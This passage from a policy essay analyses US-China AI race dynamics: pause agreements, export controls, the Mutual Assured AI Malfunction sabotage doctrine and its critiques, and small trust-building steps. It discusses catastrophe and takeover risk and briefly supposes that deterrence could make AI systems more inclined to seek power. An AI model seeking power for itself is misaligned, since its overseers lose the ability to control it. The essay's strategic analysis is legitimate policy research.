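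The example also assumes that governments see a race as less dangerous than it is in Gan's simulations. If they believed the simulated 80% risk of catastrophe, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first find restarting the race too dangerous and prefer to keep waiting, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement could hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk of a full-speed takeoff were 25% instead of 75%, the agreement would be worth less to both countries and would fail almost immediately.

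Gan suggests that a long agreement could require faster detection as time passes, or schedule an earlier restart. Limiting the supply of chips could help more, since growing compute shrinks the response window. Plan A would put new chips under joint control. Gan also assumes that the cheater would resume its entire national program, which it could hardly do in data centers full of foreign inspectors. If it had to rely on a hidden 1.5% of its chips, the share that the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors might miss, its own research would run at about 12% of its usual speed, because research speed in Gan's model depends on the square root of compute. By the simplified formula, it would then need about 26 months to catch up instead of 12, even if it could still learn from the leader as quickly as before.

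A country could also expel the inspectors and openly restart all its data centers. The other side would know at once, but would still have to restart its own program or stop its rival's before it fell behind.

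## What can be done without an agreement?

A country that can't get an agreement can still act alone. It can use a lead over its rival as time for safety work, try to slow the rival down, threaten to sabotage the rival's most dangerous projects, or take small steps that might build trust. Each of these also affects the chance of an agreement later.

### Spending a lead on safety

The leading country could stay ahead until AI becomes dangerous, then slow down and use the extra time for safety research, as Aschenbrenner recommended. The plan requires a long enough lead and a government willing to give it up.

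Most recent estimates put American AI several months ahead of Chinese AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap at "several months or more". In November 2026, Dan Wang estimated in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that American labs led by six to nine months. Later that month, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

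Other reports make the race look closer. In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the others. For example, the best American model might score 93% on a test and the best Chinese model 90%. If American models took nine months to make that improvement, China would be both three points and nine months behind. Scores for released models also leave out any stronger models that companies use only internally.

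In Gan's model, a leader six months ahead can stop for about a year before its rival catches up, which is only the low end of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

The leader can also slow down too much. Gan finds that if American labs followed his best common rule, which leaves only 0.06% of compute for capability research, a foreign rival racing six months behind would overtake them after about 14 months. To stay ahead until the takeoff period ends, the labs would have to use at least 0.85%. If they kept safety research at 5% of compute, their safest choice would be to use 2.5% for capability research, which lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 57%.

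No single company can use its country's lead over China to slow down, because its domestic competitors would probably overtake it long before China caught up. A law could slow them all, but the government would have to choose when without knowing exactly how far behind China was.

A leader that slowed down openly would give its rival good evidence that it wanted restraint, which could make an agreement easier. Trying to get far ahead first could make one harder. Katzke and Futerman warn that it could provoke an attack, and note that Chinese strategists think stability depends on the two powers remaining vulnerable to each other.

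### Slowing the rival down

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it loosened the limits in 2025 and tightened them again in November 2026.

Amodei had asked for stricter controls in his September essay. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China, which lets a company use advanced chips without importing them.

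Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and Chinese chipmakers are far from closing the gap. An analysis described in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That share could fall even if Huawei produces more, since Nvidia may grow faster.

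Export controls only partly explain why Chinese companies have less compute than American ones. Brookings also points to a shortage of money. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. American companies would probably have more compute even without the controls.

It is less clear that the controls have widened the gap between the two countries' models. After four years of restrictions, Chinese companies are still less than a year behind. They might have caught up without the restrictions, but this can't be tested. The Decoder reports that Anthropic partly blames smuggling and Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centers for the narrow gap. Chinese developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation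 among the pressures on Chinese labs. The chip limits of November 2026 are too recent to explain much of the current gap.

Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The company competes with Chinese developers, so its interest in export controls is commercial as well as political.

Protecting research from theft might gain more time than restricting chips. Gan calculates how long the leader could pause without being overtaken, and the chance of a global catastrophe if it paused for that long:

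| Measure against the follower | Longest pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Chip limits halve the growth of its research capacity | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Chip limits slow its own research by 25% | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Better security halves the rate at which it learns from the leader | 15.2 months | 18% |

Slowing the follower's research by 25% requires taking away about 44% of its compute, and gains the leader only six weeks. Security gains the leader more time because the follower initially gets most of its progress from the leader. But Gan doesn't estimate what either measure would cost, and halving the spread of ideas could be very hard because engineers change jobs, companies publish papers, and customers can see what a new product does.

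A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished model immediately. But Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China might not be able to compete with the same model if it had much less compute to run it on.

Export controls could make an agreement harder to reach. Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War script, according to Stan. If controls push China to make more of its own chips, an agreement would also be harder to verify, because American officials will find those chips harder to count. But controls give the United States something to trade for restraint, and would slow a breakout.

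### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state could also threaten to stop its rival by force. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known proposal of this kind in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works as follows:

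1. Each country watches the other's most advanced AI projects, at first mainly by spying.
2. It makes clear which projects it would consider a threat to its survival. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research entirely by itself.
3. If the rival goes ahead, the country sabotages the project. It might start by secretly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centers.
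4. Each country expects this response, so neither tries to build superintelligence alone.
5. Both then have a reason to accept inspections, which are safer than relying on spies and sabotage.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states would threaten sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. No state could trust a rival that was about to become all-powerful, and even the rival's allies would fear that it might lose control of its AI. MAIM is meant to make this conflict more predictable.

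The comparison with nuclear deterrence can be misleading. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Neither side attacked the other during the Cold War because striking first would not have prevented retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on the threat to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of prevention and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because those efforts included air strikes in 2025, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response.

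### Can a country see a rival's project?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for deterrence. The country making the threat needs a red line that its rival can't avoid crossing, and must be able to communicate that line and detect when the rival crosses it. The rival must believe that the country is able and willing to carry out the threat. The punishment must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must respond to costs and benefits.

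A state that can find a rival's data centers by satellite will still have difficulty judging how close the rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's creators underestimate this difficulty. MIRI adds that even developers, who know more than a foreign spy would, can't accurately predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model can gain abilities after they have tested it.

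Inspectors would help a country know when to carry out a threat of sabotage, and Hendrycks and his coauthors thought the threat itself would persuade rivals to admit them. MIRI considers this circular, because the country needs inspections for its threat to work, but rivals would admit inspectors only if the threat already worked.

A mistake could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a country that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. If the country fires missiles at the building, the conflict could become nuclear.

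Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think spies can learn a lot, because security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax". But companies may tighten their security, especially if their government is trying to protect its lead. That would deprive a rival of the information it needs for MAIM to work. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies. They might also want data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

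### Can it stop the project without war?

Sabotage may delay a project without ending it. A developer whose training run is sabotaged can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In Gan's model, destroying 11% of a country's chips would slow its AI research by only about 6%. An attacker would have to destroy three quarters of the chips to halve the speed of research.

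Mazarr and two RAND colleagues think neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MIRI's critique also draws on war games in which the two countries repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI, which slowed both down but did not stop either.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI depends on data centers that cost billions of dollars and are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. They also think a powerful state could cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years. A rival that protected itself against these threats would have less time and money for AI research, so the threats could slow it down even if they failed to stop it.

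An attacker might only need to delay the project. If China set American AI back by six to nine months, it could wipe out the American lead. But the United States could retaliate against Chinese data centers, and China might then gain nothing.

Delaney puts rough odds on the theory, taking the United States as the leader:

- There is a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
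- If so, there is a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage.
- If it does, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are personal judgments, and raising each to 80% would roughly double the result, to 51%. Delaney's figures also give about a 17% chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States refuses to back down.

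### Where is the red line?

AI takes over AI research gradually, which is harder to recognize than a nuclear explosion. A company could let AI do a little more of the work each month without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. A rival that waited until AI did all the research might have very little time left to respond.

An interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), found researchers divided over red lines. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is supposed to prevent. For example, a company might safely break a clear rule against AI writing more than 90% of its code, or might start an intelligence explosion without breaking it.

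Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. Small acts of sabotage could also warn a country that it was getting too close to the line. However, the country might mistake a warning for the start of a full attack, or not realize it had been warned. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that in most forecasts an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

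MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. Chip factories and data centers are easier to see and destroy. But such a line would hold back many useful kinds of AI, and countries would have to accept it long before the danger was obvious.

### How long could deterrence last?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that technical progress could make deterrence temporary. As algorithms and chips improve and developers learn to train one model across many sites, a country could eventually go beyond the current frontier without a large data center for its rival to attack.

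Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that deterrence might lead each country to train its AI systems to police and overpower the other, which could make those systems more likely to seek power for themselves. They are unsure whether deterrence would raise or lower the risk overall, because it would also give researchers more time to make AI safe.

Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to gain a few years, during which countries could replace spying and sabotage with verification. Rivals have little reason to admit inspectors while each still hopes to win, but the threat of sabotage could change that. Countries could also use sabotage to punish one that broke an agreement.

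The threat of attack could also make inspections harder to arrange, because it gives a country good reason to hide its data centers or divide them among many sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the US AI industry resilient enough to survive such a conflict and deter one. Mazarr similarly recommends hiding, spreading out and reinforcing AI facilities. A country that could survive an attack would have less reason to panic in a crisis, but inspectors would have much more trouble finding everything it owned.

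### Small steps that need little trust

An incident hotline, like the notification system the United States proposed in September, is the easiest place to start. It would be especially useful if each side had threatened sabotage, since either might then mistake an AI accident for an attack.

A hotline helps only if governments are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government might also be reluctant to report an accident that revealed how advanced its AI was. Still, a hotline does little to hinder a later agreement, and a record of honest reports could help build the trust an agreement needs.

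Shared safety research requires more from each side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that countries work together to make AI safe, prevent its misuse and help societies adapt to it, and think they could do much of this without settling their other disputes. One country could begin alone by publishing its safety methods, and would benefit if its rival used them, because an accident in either country could harm both. In Gan's model, the follower builds up safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader, so it would have a lot to learn from the leader.

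The main objection is that a method for controlling AI can also make it more useful, and a rival that feels safer may go faster, as the labs did in Gan's model. But matched safety research could make a later pause last longer.

Countries could also restrain themselves without a treaty and invite their rivals to do the same. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts about a week later. They acted quickly because they had no treaty to negotiate, but without inspections, neither country could fully check what the other had done.

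A government could similarly promise not to let AI conduct research without human supervision for six months, and renew the promise only if its rival made the same one. The rival would have trouble checking from outside whether the promise was being kept. A visible step, such as delaying a large data center, would be more convincing but also more costly.

A country could also make promises about how it would use powerful AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification for how a model should behave. Delaney suggests that the AI could also refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. But developers can't yet train models to follow such rules reliably, and other countries can't yet check whether developers have tried. *Demonstrating Restraint* also warns that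 the United States might become easier for its adversaries to coerce if it could make binding promises of this kind.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so neither country would face a sudden choice between attacking and surrendering. If he is wrong, the promise would be hardest to keep when it mattered most. If both countries believed the promise, they would have less reason to hide their data centers, which would help inspectors. But then neither could enforce an agreement by threatening sabotage. Each would have to rely on restarting its own program or on penalties such as sanctions.
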